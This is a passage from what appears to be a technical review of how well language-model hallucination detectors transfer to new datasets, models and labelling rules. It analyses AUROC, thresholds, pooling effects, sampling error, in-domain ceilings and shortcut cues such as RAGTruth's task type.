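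Switching from supplied to generated answers can make a detector fail even on the same benchmark. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ran a small pilot on TruthfulQA with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. A probe reached an AUROC of 0.943 on supplied answers. They then computed the direction from the average hidden state of correct supplied answers to the average for false ones. When they used this direction to score answers the model had written itself, the AUROC was 0.477. The same direction computed from generated answers was almost at right angles to the original, with a cosine of −0.095. The two AUROCs overstate the drop somewhat, because the 0.943 comes from a full probe and the 0.477 from a simple difference between averages. In the base version of the model, that simpler detector scored 0.815 on supplied answers.

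The model that writes the answers can also change between training and testing. Researchers sometimes train a probe on the hidden states of an observer model, a second language model that processes the finished answer. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues, 2023) used LLaMA-2 7B and 70B as observers of answers written by LLaMA-2 13B. Probes on the observers detected hallucinations about as well as probes on the 13B model's own hidden states, but they had been trained on the 13B model's answers, so the experiment did not test them on an unfamiliar model's writing. *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026) tested transfer between models on TriviaQA and found that detection can work on answers from another model family, though smaller detector models generally did worse on answers from stronger models.

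Finally, a new labelling rule can change a detector's score even if the answers stay the same. Suppose a detector reproduces one team's yes/no labels perfectly, and a second team's labels differ for a tenth of the answers in each class. The detector then catches 90% of the answers the second team labels as hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of those it labels as correct, which gives an AUROC of 0.90. The move from RAGTruth to SQuAD also changes the labeller, from human annotators to a LLaMA-3 70B judge.

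### Hallucinations as out-of-distribution events

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) uses "out of distribution" to describe the hallucination itself. The idea comes from research on classifiers. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs will still output "cat" or "dog" for a photo of a horse, and out-of-distribution detection tries to catch such inputs. The paper treats a language model as a classifier that chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, and treats hallucinations as out of distribution, like the horse photo.

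One of their scores measures how far the last hidden state is from the point where a different token would become the most probable. They treat a short distance as a sign of uncertainty, because a small change would alter the output. They average the distance over likely alternative tokens and over the whole answer. On commonsense questions with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, this score had an AUROC of 0.69, compared with 0.63 for a score based on the model's token probabilities.

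In this sense, a single answer can be out of distribution even when the rest of the dataset is familiar. Research on transfer applies the term to a whole dataset that differs from the detector's training data, so correct answers can be out of distribution too. Liu and colleagues' score could also work on one dataset and fail on another.

### A failed threshold or a failed ranking

A detector can fail on new data because its old threshold no longer fits, or because its scores no longer rank hallucinated answers above correct ones. A derivation shows that a linear probe can still rank answers as well as before even when its old threshold no longer fits.

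Before the logistic function, the probe's score is $s(h) = w \cdot h + b$. Suppose the new dataset displaces every hidden state by the same vector $c$, perhaps because its prompts have a different format. The score becomes

$$s(h + c) = w \cdot h + b + w \cdot c = s(h) + w \cdot c$$

The extra term is the same for every answer, so it shifts all the scores equally and doesn't change their order or the AUROC within that dataset. The old threshold may now flag every answer, but shifting it by the same amount would make it work as well as before.

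For a linear probe, an AUROC near 0.5 is therefore a more serious failure, which a new threshold cannot fix. The scores no longer separate hallucinated from correct answers, because the difference between them no longer lies along $w$. Displacing every hidden state by the same amount cannot cause this in a linear probe, but it can in other classifiers. A random forest compares individual numbers in the hidden state with fixed limits, so a displacement can push every answer past the same limits and give them all the same score.

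Measures that depend on a threshold, such as F1, cannot separate poor ranking from a badly placed threshold. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated) and recall (the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags). CH-Wang and colleagues trained a probe on natural hallucinations in news summaries and tested it on summaries with errors that people had inserted. Its F1 was 0.17, compared with 0.86 for a probe trained on the edited summaries. Half of the edited summaries contained errors, so an F1 of 0.17 means that the probe flagged fewer than a fifth of those with errors. It may have ranked the summaries badly, or its threshold may have been too high, since only 28% of the natural summaries contained hallucinations. CH-Wang and colleagues suggest that different annotation instructions also contributed.

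The same uncertainty affects the drop from 0.80 to 0.51 that Dubanowska and colleagues found. If a detector outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{hit rate} + 1 - \text{false-alarm rate}\right)$$

An AUROC computed from yes/no decisions equals the recall averaged over the two classes, which is exactly 0.5 if the detector flags everything. The published AUROCs for logistic regression and the random forest almost always match the average recall, and the sparse-autoencoder classifier gets exactly 0.5000 wherever it flags every answer. These figures were probably computed from yes/no decisions, in which case a misplaced threshold could account for part of the drop. SAPLMA is an exception, because it flagged every hallucinated answer on SQuAD and nearly all the correct ones but had an AUROC of 0.55. It does seem to have failed to rank hallucinated answers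 above correct ones there.

### Pooled datasets and hallucination rates

The derivation only holds within one dataset. If researchers pool several datasets, the AUROC also counts pairs of answers from different datasets, and a displacement can change which answer in those pairs scores higher. Take two datasets of equal size, each half hallucinated and each ranked perfectly. If all the scores in one are higher than all the scores in the other, a quarter of the pairs are in the wrong order and the pooled AUROC is 0.75.

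Pooling can also make a detector look better. Suppose a detector ranks answers at chance within each of two datasets of equal size, but 80% of the answers in the first are hallucinated and only 20% in the second. If every answer in the first dataset scores higher than every answer in the second, the pooled AUROC is 0.80. This probably explains why ReDeEP scored higher on RAGTruth as a whole than on any of its three tasks.

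*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compares six methods that score answers without hidden-state probes, for example by asking the model to rate its own answer. Four small models each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, and hallucinated on 93% of TruthfulQA, 74% of Natural Questions (real Google searches) and 2.5% of ARC-Challenge (school science questions). Because these rates differ so much, about 87% of the pairs in the pooled data compare answers from different datasets, and the same arithmetic applies to any detector. One method, which checks claims against retrieved documents, scored 0.62 on TruthfulQA and 0.61 on Natural Questions, but 0.45 on the pooled data.

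Cherif also chose the threshold with the best F1 on each dataset and applied it to the others. The table gives the results, averaged over the six methods. The last row adds the F1 of a rule that flags every answer, which is $2p/(1+p)$ because the rule has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the hallucination rate $p$.

| Threshold chosen on | F1 on ARC-Challenge (2.5% hallucinated) | F1 on Natural Questions (74%) | F1 on TruthfulQA (93%) |
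|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag every answer) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Flagging every answer (the last row) would score higher on both Natural Questions and TruthfulQA than transferring a detector between them, even though the transfer scores look excellent. The same thresholds do badly on ARC-Challenge, where only 5 of the 200 answers are hallucinated. Cherif also concludes that the pattern is due more to hallucination rates than to differences between the methods.

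### Scores below 0.5

An AUROC well below 0.5 means that correct answers tend to score higher than hallucinated ones. Vaddi and Vaddi trained a detector on code questions with the open model Nemotron-4B, and it scored 0.21 on moral questions. Their detectors are logistic regressions on individual MLP neurons, and they conclude that neurons which predict hallucinations in code predict correct answers in moral reasoning. However, this detector scored only 0.56 on code, so it had barely learned to recognize hallucinations there. It may have learned something else, such as which of two possible answers the model gave, that happens to correlate with correct answers on the moral questions.

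Reversing the detector's scores would turn 0.21 into 0.79, but nobody would know to do this without labelled answers from the new dataset. Cherif reversed the scores of three of the six methods in *HalluScan*, including semantic entropy, after seeing that they gave correct answers slightly higher scores. According to Cherif, the small models tended to repeat a common misconception when they were wrong and gave more varied answers when they were right.

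Orgad and colleagues tested transfer among ten datasets and reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, so that reversed signals would count. This is reasonable for testing whether the direction contains any information about errors in the new dataset. It is misleading as an estimate of how a detector would perform in use, because an AUROC of 0.3 is reported as 0.7. It also keeps every score at or above 0.5, so random variation around 0.5 raises the average instead of cancelling out. A value slightly above 0.5 is therefore not evidence of transfer.

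### Sampling error

The size of these random errors depends on the number of test answers. For a detector with no ability to rank $m$ hallucinated and $n$ correct answers, the standard error of the AUROC is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{m + n + 1}{12\,mn}}$$

With 75 answers of each kind, this is $\sqrt{151/67{,}500}$, or about 0.047. Roughly 95% of useless detectors would score between 0.41 and 0.59, so a result of 0.55 cannot be distinguished from 0.5. A study would need about 260 answers of each kind for 0.55 to fall just outside the 95% range. If researchers reported the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, useless detectors tested on 75 answers of each kind would average about 0.54.

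The standard error of an AUROC depends mostly on the size of the rarer class. Cherif's ARC-Challenge data has 195 correct answers but only 5 hallucinated ones, so the standard error at chance is 0.13. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the formula assumes independent answers and the four models answered the same 50 questions.

Vaddi and Vaddi computed each transfer score from between 26 and 264 test answers. With 26 answers, the standard error is 0.115 even if they are evenly split. If the score of 0.21 came from a test set that small, it would be 2.5 standard errors below chance. That is weak evidence of a real effect, because 0.21 is one of the lowest of 150 transfer scores. With 100 evenly split answers, it would be five standard errors below, which is very unlikely to happen by chance.

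### The in-domain ceiling

Even a precise transfer score is hard to interpret on its own, because some datasets are much easier than others. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five detectors on four benchmarks with source texts. All five had an F1 above 0.8 on HaluEval, but none reached 0.7 on the benchmarks with naturally occurring hallucinations. Papers should therefore report a transfer score with an in-domain ceiling, which is the score of the same kind of detector trained on the target dataset.

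| Trained on | Tested on | Transfer AUROC | In-domain ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical questions) | 0.868 | 0.969 |
| TriviaQA | NQ-Open | 0.721 | 0.702 |
| Each of five other fields (average) | Moral questions | 0.574 | 0.846 |
| Each of five other fields (average) | Code questions | 0.515 | 0.585 |

The first two rows come from *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* and the others from Vaddi and Vaddi, averaged over five models. The BioASQ transfer score is much higher than the NQ-Open score, but it is 0.10 below its ceiling, while the NQ-Open score is slightly above its own. (A score can exceed the ceiling because another dataset may offer more or cleaner training examples.) Transfer lowers the score by only 0.07 on code questions, compared with 0.27 on moral questions, because the ceiling for code is already close to chance. In both cases, the transferred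 detectors keep only about a fifth of the ceiling's advantage over chance.

Comparing a transfer score with the score on the original dataset is less informative. Probes in *Grounding Probes* scored between 0.84 and 0.94 on HaluEval's questions, and for three of the four observer models they scored higher there than on RAGTruth. This could still be a loss, because a detector trained for HaluEval might score higher. *TriLens* (2026) avoids the problem by using each of four benchmarks for both training and testing, so the average in-domain score is also the average ceiling. In its tests, SAPLMA averaged 0.78 in-domain and 0.68 on transfer.

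A ceiling also helps to interpret the drop from 0.80 on RAGTruth to 0.51 on SQuAD. A logistic regression that Dubanowska and colleagues trained on SQuAD itself scored only 0.69, so the loss from transfer is 0.17 instead of 0.28. ReDeEP scored 0.52 on SQuAD whether it was tuned on RAGTruth or on SQuAD. Because it didn't work on SQuAD even when tuned there, its poor result can't be used to judge how well it transfers.

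## How detectors score on datasets they were not trained on

### From RAGTruth to SQuAD and back

Dubanowska and colleagues trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, then tested them on LLaMA-2 7B's answers to SQuAD questions, in most cases keeping the layer and settings that had worked best on RAGTruth. On SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.514 for logistic regression (down from 0.80 on RAGTruth), 0.503 for the random forest, 0.485 for the sparse-autoencoder classifier, 0.552 for SAPLMA and 0.516 for ReDeEP.

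None of these scores is clearly different from chance. The sparse-autoencoder classifier's precision and recall are consistent with a test set of 143 hallucinated and 144 correct answers, which gives a standard error of about 0.03 in AUROC. If the other test sets were about as large, even SAPLMA's 0.552 could easily be due to chance. But tests of this size also can't rule out slight transfer, such as a true AUROC of 0.55.

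Training on more similar data did not help. RAGTruth's question task resembles SQuAD, since both ask a model to answer questions from a short passage, but detectors trained only on that task scored between 0.49 and 0.51 on SQuAD. Changing the language model did not help either. With LLaMA-3 8B and Phi-3.5 Mini, a small Microsoft model, logistic regression and the random forest scored between 0.50 and 0.51.

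The detectors score poorly on unfamiliar data partly because they are weak even in-domain. On RAGTruth's question task, their in-domain scores range from 0.57 for SAPLMA to 0.71 for the sparse-autoencoder classifier. On SQuAD, the ceilings for three of the detectors are only 0.66 to 0.69. Those ceilings are still 0.16 to 0.19 above chance, but the same kinds of detector scored at most 0.014 above chance on SQuAD when trained on RAGTruth. Weak detection therefore doesn't explain why they lost almost all of their advantage over chance.

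ReDeEP's AUROC on SQuAD is 0.5163 whether its settings come from RAGTruth or SQuAD, but its recall is 0.71 with RAGTruth's settings and 0.97 with SQuAD's. For LLaMA-3 8B, the AUROC is also the same with both settings, at 0.5851. Probably only the threshold differed between the two runs. If so, the experiment did not test whether ReDeEP's other settings transfer.

The change from human labels to those of a LLaMA-3 70B judge is unlikely to account for much of the loss. Suppose the two labelling procedures would disagree about a fraction $d$ of the answers in each class, the classes are equally large, and the disagreements are unrelated to the detector's score. A detector with an AUROC of $A$ under one set of labels then has

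$$A' = 0.5 + (1 - 2d)(A - 0.5)$$

under the other. If $A$ is 0.69 and the labels disagree about a fifth of the answers, $A'$ is 0.61. To bring it down to 0.51, they would have to disagree about 46% of the answers. Disagreements that do depend on the detector's score could do more damage, for instance if the detector had learned to recognize true but unsupported details.

Training on SQuAD and testing on RAGTruth gave similar results. Logistic regression scored 0.51 on RAGTruth's questions, 0.54 on its business descriptions and 0.49 on its summaries, compared with 0.64 to 0.69 for probes trained on those tasks. On all three tasks together it scored 0.45, lower than on any one of them. Its F1 of 0.16 on the business descriptions suggests that it flagged hardly any of them, although 82% contained hallucinations. This would lower the pooled score. The sparse-autoencoder classifier flagged every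 answer in RAGTruth, so its AUROC of 0.500 doesn't show whether it could still rank them.

Dubanowska and colleagues also tested ReDeEP on RAGTruth and Dolly, another set of answers based on supplied texts, using settings tuned on the other dataset, this time with LLaMA-3 8B. On Dolly, the AUROC was 0.622 with settings tuned there and 0.501 with settings from RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, it fell only from 0.754 to 0.723 with settings from Dolly, but these scores cover all of RAGTruth, where a detector can score almost 0.72 just by telling the three tasks apart.

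The Dolly test is very small. ReDeEP's recall of 0.8684 equals 33 out of 38, so there may have been only 38 hallucinated answers. If so, a score at chance would have a standard error of at least 0.047, and even the better score of 0.622 would be at most 2.6 standard errors above 0.5. A logistic regression trained on Dolly with LLaMA-2 7B scored 0.81, but its published figures exactly fit a test set of only 15 answers.

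### Between the tasks of RAGTruth

For LLaMA-2 7B, Dubanowska and colleagues trained each detector on one of RAGTruth's three tasks at a time and tested it on all three. This gave each detector three scores on the task it was trained on and six on other tasks, which the table averages.

| Detector | Same task (average AUROC) | Other tasks (average AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.58 | 0.52 |
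| Random forest | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Sparse-autoencoder classifier | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| SAPLMA | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Weak detection matters much more here than on SQuAD, because a detector that scores only 0.58 on the task it was trained on has little room to drop on another. These same-task scores are low partly because the experiment used the layer that worked best across all three tasks. On questions, for example, logistic regression scored 0.57 with this layer, compared with 0.69 in the main results.

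SAPLMA's average score barely drops on datasets it was not trained on. When trained on summaries, it scored 0.65 on business descriptions, compared with 0.53 when trained on descriptions. Only 27 of the 150 test descriptions were faithful, so the standard error is about 0.06 and the result is modest evidence of transfer. With LLaMA-3 8B, random forests trained on the other two tasks scored 0.63 and 0.61 on questions, against a ceiling of 0.74.

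Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that none of the methods they considered does better than random out of distribution. This fits the SQuAD results well but is slightly too strong for their own cross-task results. When they list the limits of their work, they say more carefully that their results don't prove such detectors impossible, and that some approach might do clearly better than chance on particular pairs of datasets. They also think a narrower definition of hallucination, such as untruthful answers only, might make transfer easier.

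### A transfer table for six benchmarks

Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their detector DRIFT on every pairing of six benchmarks, with Llama-3.3-70B as the language model. Two of the benchmarks are new here, MedHallu (medical questions) and a set of legal questions about court cases. They used about 500 answers from each benchmark, except TruthfulQA, which had 1,634, and set aside 80% for training. In the table, each row is a training set and each column a test set. The last row gives DRIFT's scores from the main part of their paper, where it was trained and tested on the same benchmark.

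| Trained on | HaluEval | MedHallu | TruthfulQA | Legal | RAGTruth | HaluBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 0.640 | 0.499 | 0.602 | 0.504 | 0.507 | 0.725 |
| MedHallu | 0.489 | 0.401 | 0.482 | 0.531 | 0.507 | 0.327 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.517 | 0.518 | 0.595 | 0.480 | 0.522 | 0.586 |
| Legal | 0.592 | 0.501 | 0.496 | 0.478 | 0.464 | 0.346 |
| RAGTruth | 0.452 | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.464 | 0.437 | 0.307 |
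| HaluBench | 0.560 | 0.519 | 0.595 | 0.481 | 0.522 | 0.804 |
| Same benchmark, main results | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The 30 transfer scores average 0.50. However, the six scores on the diagonal, where training and test data come from the same benchmark, average only 0.56, and three of them are below 0.5. A detector that has learned nothing useful about MedHallu, the legal questions or RAGTruth can't be expected to work on another benchmark.

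The diagonal should also match the last row, but every value on it is lower, by 0.32 on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu don't explain this, and an appendix gives yet another score for MedHallu, 0.89 instead of 0.55. The choice of ceiling can change the conclusion about transfer. On TruthfulQA, detectors trained on HaluEval and HaluBench scored 0.602 and 0.595. These scores are no lower than the 0.595 on the diagonal, but they are about 0.13 below the 0.73 in the main results.

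Hussain and Kantarcioglu conclude that probes transfer well between benchmarks of the same type, meaning those with supplied answers or those with generated answers, and fail between types. Their example of good transfer within a type is from HaluEval to HaluBench (0.725), but elsewhere in the paper they class HaluEval as supplied and HaluBench as generated. With those labels, the average transfer score is 0.503 within a type and 0.505 between types. If HaluBench is counted as supplied, which fits how its makers built it, the averages become 0.52 and 0.48. Neither pair of averages supports their conclusion. The 0.725 may also be partly due to overlap, because HaluEval is one of the sources of HaluBench.

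Three of the scores on HaluBench are 0.31, 0.33 and 0.35, far below the 0.5 expected by chance. With 100 test answers the standard error would be 0.058, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain these scores. They come from detectors that also scored below 0.5 on their own benchmarks. These detectors may have learned something unrelated to hallucination, such as the length or style of an answer, that happens to correlate with correct answers in HaluBench.

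The paper is also inconsistent about RAGTruth. Hussain and Kantarcioglu write that every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57 on it and that none was significantly better than chance. But their results table lists 0.39 for PRISM and 0.78 for a method that samples ten answers and feeds the variance of their hidden states to a logistic regression. The same table lists 0.57 as the best score on RAGTruth and gives no reason for leaving out the 0.78.

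Based on these results, they call RAGTruth an unsolved benchmark for detectors that use activations. Later work doesn't support this. The linear probes in *Grounding Probes* scored between 0.88 and 0.89 on RAGTruth overall and between 0.77 and 0.88 on single tasks. These probes used the hidden states of observer models that had not written the answers, so DRIFT can't have failed mainly because the answers came from other models.

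The amount of training data is a more likely reason. *Grounding Probes* used 15,090 labelled answers, while Hussain and Kantarcioglu had about 400. In a smaller experiment with 5,000 answers, the observer probes scored between 0.73 and 0.80. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that results on RAGTruth varied widely between random seeds, even with all 400 training answers, so the RAGTruth row and column of their transfer table are poor evidence about transfer.

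### Hallucination neurons in six fields

Weak detection is less of a problem in the study by Vaddi and Vaddi, because most of their detectors work well on the data they were trained for. It tests a claim by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, that a tiny set of neurons predicts hallucination across very different questions. The neurons are the individual units inside a model's MLPs. Vaddi and Vaddi measure the contribution of neuron $j$ as

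$$c_j = a_j \, \lVert w_j \rVert$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\lVert w_j \rVert$ is the length of the vector of weights through which it affects the hidden state. A logistic regression then predicts hallucination from the contributions of all the neurons in the model. It has a penalty on the absolute size of the weights (an L1 penalty), which sets most of them to exactly zero. The neurons that keep a weight are the "hallucination neurons".

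Gao and colleagues trained classifiers that read "hallucination neurons" on TriviaQA for six models. Their average accuracy was 79% on TriviaQA, 69% on NQ-Open and 71% on biomedical questions from BioASQ. Classifiers that read the same number of random neurons averaged 62%, 57% and 58%. On questions about invented things, such as a medicine that doesn't exist, the hallucination-neuron classifiers averaged 81%, but only 43% for Llama-3.1-8B. Gao and colleagues describe these results as strong generalization, but all four datasets consist of short factual questions, and the paper doesn't report how accurate classifiers trained directly on each of the last three would be.

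Vaddi and Vaddi ran a much harder test, using six fields with 1,000 questions each and five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a classifier on each field and tested it on all six. This gave 30 tests within a field and 150 between fields. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a field and 0.563 between fields. All five models showed a gap, from 0.16 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.29 for Phi-3.5-mini.

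| Field | Task and answer format | Same field | From the other five fields | To the other five fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Trivia, free text | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Law | Holding of a court case, five choices | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Finance | Sentiment of a sentence, three choices | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.56 |
| Science | School questions, four choices | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Morality | Judgment of an action, two choices | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
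| Code | Security flaw or not, two choices | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Except for code, every field has a ceiling of about 0.80 or more, so the classifiers' scores had room to fall. This makes the results stronger evidence of failed transfer than those of either of the other two studies. But the answer format usually changed along with the subject and the task. Hallucination here means a wrong answer, which for finance is a wrong guess about whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral.

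The best transfer was between law and science, with averages of 0.70 from law to science and 0.72 in the other direction. For Mistral-7B the scores were 0.87 and 0.85, close to the ceilings of 0.93 and 0.86. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that this is because both fields depend on structured logical reasoning. But they are also the only two fields in which the model picks from four or five candidate answers, so the shared format could be the reason instead. A shared format is not always enough, since moral questions and code both have two choices and transfer poorly to each other, though that may be because the classifiers for code barely worked even on code. Testing free-text questions about law and science could separate the two explanations.

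An average close to 0.5 also hides strong effects in opposite directions. Sixteen of the 150 transfer scores are above 0.70 and ten are below 0.40. Classifiers trained on law averaged 0.55 on moral questions, close to chance, but the scores for individual models were 0.78 (Nemotron-4B), 0.75 (Qwen2.5-3B), 0.60 (Llama-3.1-8B), 0.37 (Mistral-7B) and 0.26 (Phi-3.5-mini). Phi-3.5-mini had 192 test answers, so its score is more than five standard errors below chance if the two classes were about equal in size.

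These classifiers evidently respond to something correlated with errors on moral questions, but the correlation is positive in some models and negative in others. They may be responding to which of the two answers the model gives, though nobody has tested this. If one model mostly errs by condemning harmless actions and another by excusing harmful ones, the same signal would predict errors in the first and correct answers in the second.

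Some of the extreme scores come from very few answers. The highest, 0.88 for Llama-3.1-8B when the detector was trained on general knowledge and tested on morality, is based on 26 answers. The lowest, 0.21 for Nemotron-4B from code to morality, is based on 66. If those 66 were evenly split between correct and hallucinated answers, 0.21 would be about four standard errors below chance, which is unlikely to be luck.

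The transfer gap alone doesn't establish Vaddi and Vaddi's conclusion that different fields have different hallucination neurons, because the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest. When they retrained classifiers on the same field with a new random seed, the two sets of neurons overlapped by only 0.47 on average (the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set). In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 19 of 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one neuron the classifier had not selected.

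That study also shows that classifiers can transfer without sharing any neurons. Its BioASQ and NQ-Open classifiers had no neurons in common, but the BioASQ classifier had an AUROC of 0.65 on NQ-Open, and the NQ-Open classifier had 0.81 on BioASQ. Over all six transfers between TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, the average AUROC was 0.73, against 0.83 in-domain. The classifiers therefore kept about two-thirds of their advantage over chance, while Vaddi and Vaddi's kept less than a quarter.

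Much of the difference probably comes from the data. The three datasets in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* all have short factual questions with free-text answers, and the study kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, which removed the borderline cases. The two studies also used different models, so comparing them doesn't show how much each difference matters.

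The old threshold still worked in some of these transfers but not in others. The TriviaQA classifier had a balanced accuracy (the average of the share of hallucinations it flagged and the share of correct answers it passed) of 0.78 on BioASQ and 0.65 on NQ-Open, and the NQ-Open classifier scored 0.62 on TriviaQA. But the BioASQ classifier scored only 0.50 on both other datasets, no better than guessing, and the NQ-Open classifier scored 0.54 on BioASQ despite its AUROC of 0.81.

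### Moving a detector to another model

In all these experiments, the detector was trained and tested on inputs from the same language model. *CHORD* (2026) included a pilot study that tested detectors across three models, each with about 8 billion parameters. Using questions from seven datasets, it trained SAPLMA, semantic entropy probes and a third detector on the hidden states of one model, then applied them directly to the hidden states of the other two. All three detectors did well on the original model but scored close to chance on the others.

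A detector's failure on a different language model is less surprising than its failure on new data. There is no reason to expect separately trained models to store the same information in the same positions of a hidden state, even if their hidden states are equally long. Changing the numerical precision of a single model can also lower a detector's score. *Grounding Probes* reports that AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16 when precision accidentally differed between training and testing.

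### Transfer scores and ceilings

The table below compares transfer scores on new data with the in-domain ceilings. The last three rows are averages over every transfer in the study, and the ceiling for Hussain and Kantarcioglu is the average of the diagonal in their transfer table.

| Study | Detector and model | Trained or tuned on | Tested on | In-domain ceiling (AUROC) | Transfer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
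| Dubanowska and colleagues | Logistic regression, LLaMA-2 7B | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Random forest, LLaMA-2 7B | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | Sparse-autoencoder classifier, LLaMA-2 7B | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | SAPLMA, LLaMA-2 7B | RAGTruth | SQuAD | Not reported | 0.55 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | ReDeEP, LLaMA-2 7B | RAGTruth | SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.52 |
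| Dubanowska and colleagues | Logistic regression, LLaMA-2 7B | SQuAD | RAGTruth questions | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Dubanowska and colleagues | ReDeEP, LLaMA-3 8B | RAGTruth | Dolly | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Hussain and Kantarcioglu | DRIFT, Llama-3.3-70B | One of six benchmarks | The other five | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | Neuron classifiers, five models | One of six fields | The other five | 0.78 | 0.56 |
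| *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* | Neuron classifiers, Gemma 3 4B | One of three question sets | The other two | 0.83 | 0.73 |

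## Cues in the training data that stand in for hallucination

The detectors in these experiments may have failed on new data because they never learned to recognize hallucinations. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) illustrate the problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* with a program that tells photos of cows from photos of camels. If all the cows in the training photos stand on grass and all the camels on sand, the program can label every photo correctly from the ground alone. It will then label a cow on a beach as a camel. The ground is a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the label in one dataset but has nothing to do with its meaning.

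A detector that relies on a cue as a shortcut should do well on new answers from its own dataset. Its score should drop to chance where the cue is missing, and below chance where the cue goes with the opposite label. Many transfer results fit this pattern, but other explanations predict much the same scores. Researchers can test the shortcut explanation only once they name the cue. They can then check whether the cue alone scores as well as the detector, and whether the detector still works when they hold the cue constant.

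### The task as a cue

RAGTruth mixes questions, business descriptions and news summaries, and LLaMA-2 7B hallucinated much more often in the descriptions than in the other two tasks. To see how much a detector could gain from this difference, Dubanowska and colleagues built a classifier that flags every business description and nothing else, regardless of the answer's content.

They don't list how many test answers contained hallucinations, but their cross-task results allow an inference. Several detectors in those tests flagged every answer, and the precision of such a detector equals the share of answers that are hallucinated. The precisions were 0.820 for descriptions, 0.347 for questions and 0.340 for summaries. With 150 test answers per task, that makes 123, 52 and 51 hallucinated answers. The classifier therefore catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers and wrongly flags 27 of the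 224 correct ones:

$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{123}{226} + 1 - \frac{27}{224}\right) = 0.712$$

This matches the published score. The same counts reproduce the published correlation between the classifier's output and the labels (0.449), so the counts are very likely right.

The table compares the classifier with four versions of trained or tuned detectors. Dubanowska and colleagues took the detectors' scores from the paper that introduced ReDeEP.

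| AUROC on all of RAGTruth | LLaMA-2 7B | LLaMA-2 13B | LLaMA-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every business description | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| SAPLMA | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.71 |
| ReDeEP (token version) | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| ReDeEP (passage version) | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.73 |

No detector beats the classifier by more than 0.035 for any of the three models.

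ReDeEP does much worse on single tasks, where the cue is constant. For LLaMA-2 7B, the token version scored 0.636 on questions, 0.577 on summaries and 0.395 on descriptions, but 0.732 on all three together. By the inferred counts, the pooled AUROC compares 226 × 224 = 50,624 pairs of answers, and only 27% of these pairs come from the same task. The published scores imply that ReDeEP correctly ranks about 55% of the same-task pairs and about 80% of the mixed pairs, compared with 50% and 79% for the classifier that uses only the task. Nearly all of ReDeEP's overall advantage over chance could therefore come from telling the tasks apart.

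ReDeEP's score of 0.395 on descriptions is not clearly different from 0.5, because only 27 of the 150 descriptions were faithful. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 24 of those 27, but only 92 of the 123 hallucinated ones. For LLaMA-2 13B, ReDeEP scored 0.67 on the same task.

A detector can use the task as a cue only if the model's activations encode it. Prompts for business descriptions include data in JSON, a format for structured text. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a logistic regression to recognize these prompts from LLaMA-2 7B's last-layer hidden state at the last token, and it made no mistakes on the test set. ReDeEP has no such probe, but Sun and colleagues chose some of its MLPs because their scores correlated with the hallucination labels in the pooled training data, and this would favour any MLP that behaves differently on business descriptions.

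The task cannot explain everything the detectors pick up. Logistic regression on LLaMA-2 7B's activations scored 0.80 on the pooled data, well above 0.71, and between 0.64 and 0.69 on single tasks, so it must be using either a real sign of hallucination or a cue that varies within a task. The classifier also benefits from this test set. On the full collection of LLaMA-2 7B's responses, where 52% of the answers to questions and 46% of the summaries contain hallucinations, the same classifier would score only about 0.68.

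This cue could explain why detectors trained on all of RAGTruth failed on SQuAD. No SQuAD prompt contains JSON, so a detector that had mainly learned to spot business descriptions would have no basis for telling SQuAD answers apart.

### The wording of the answers

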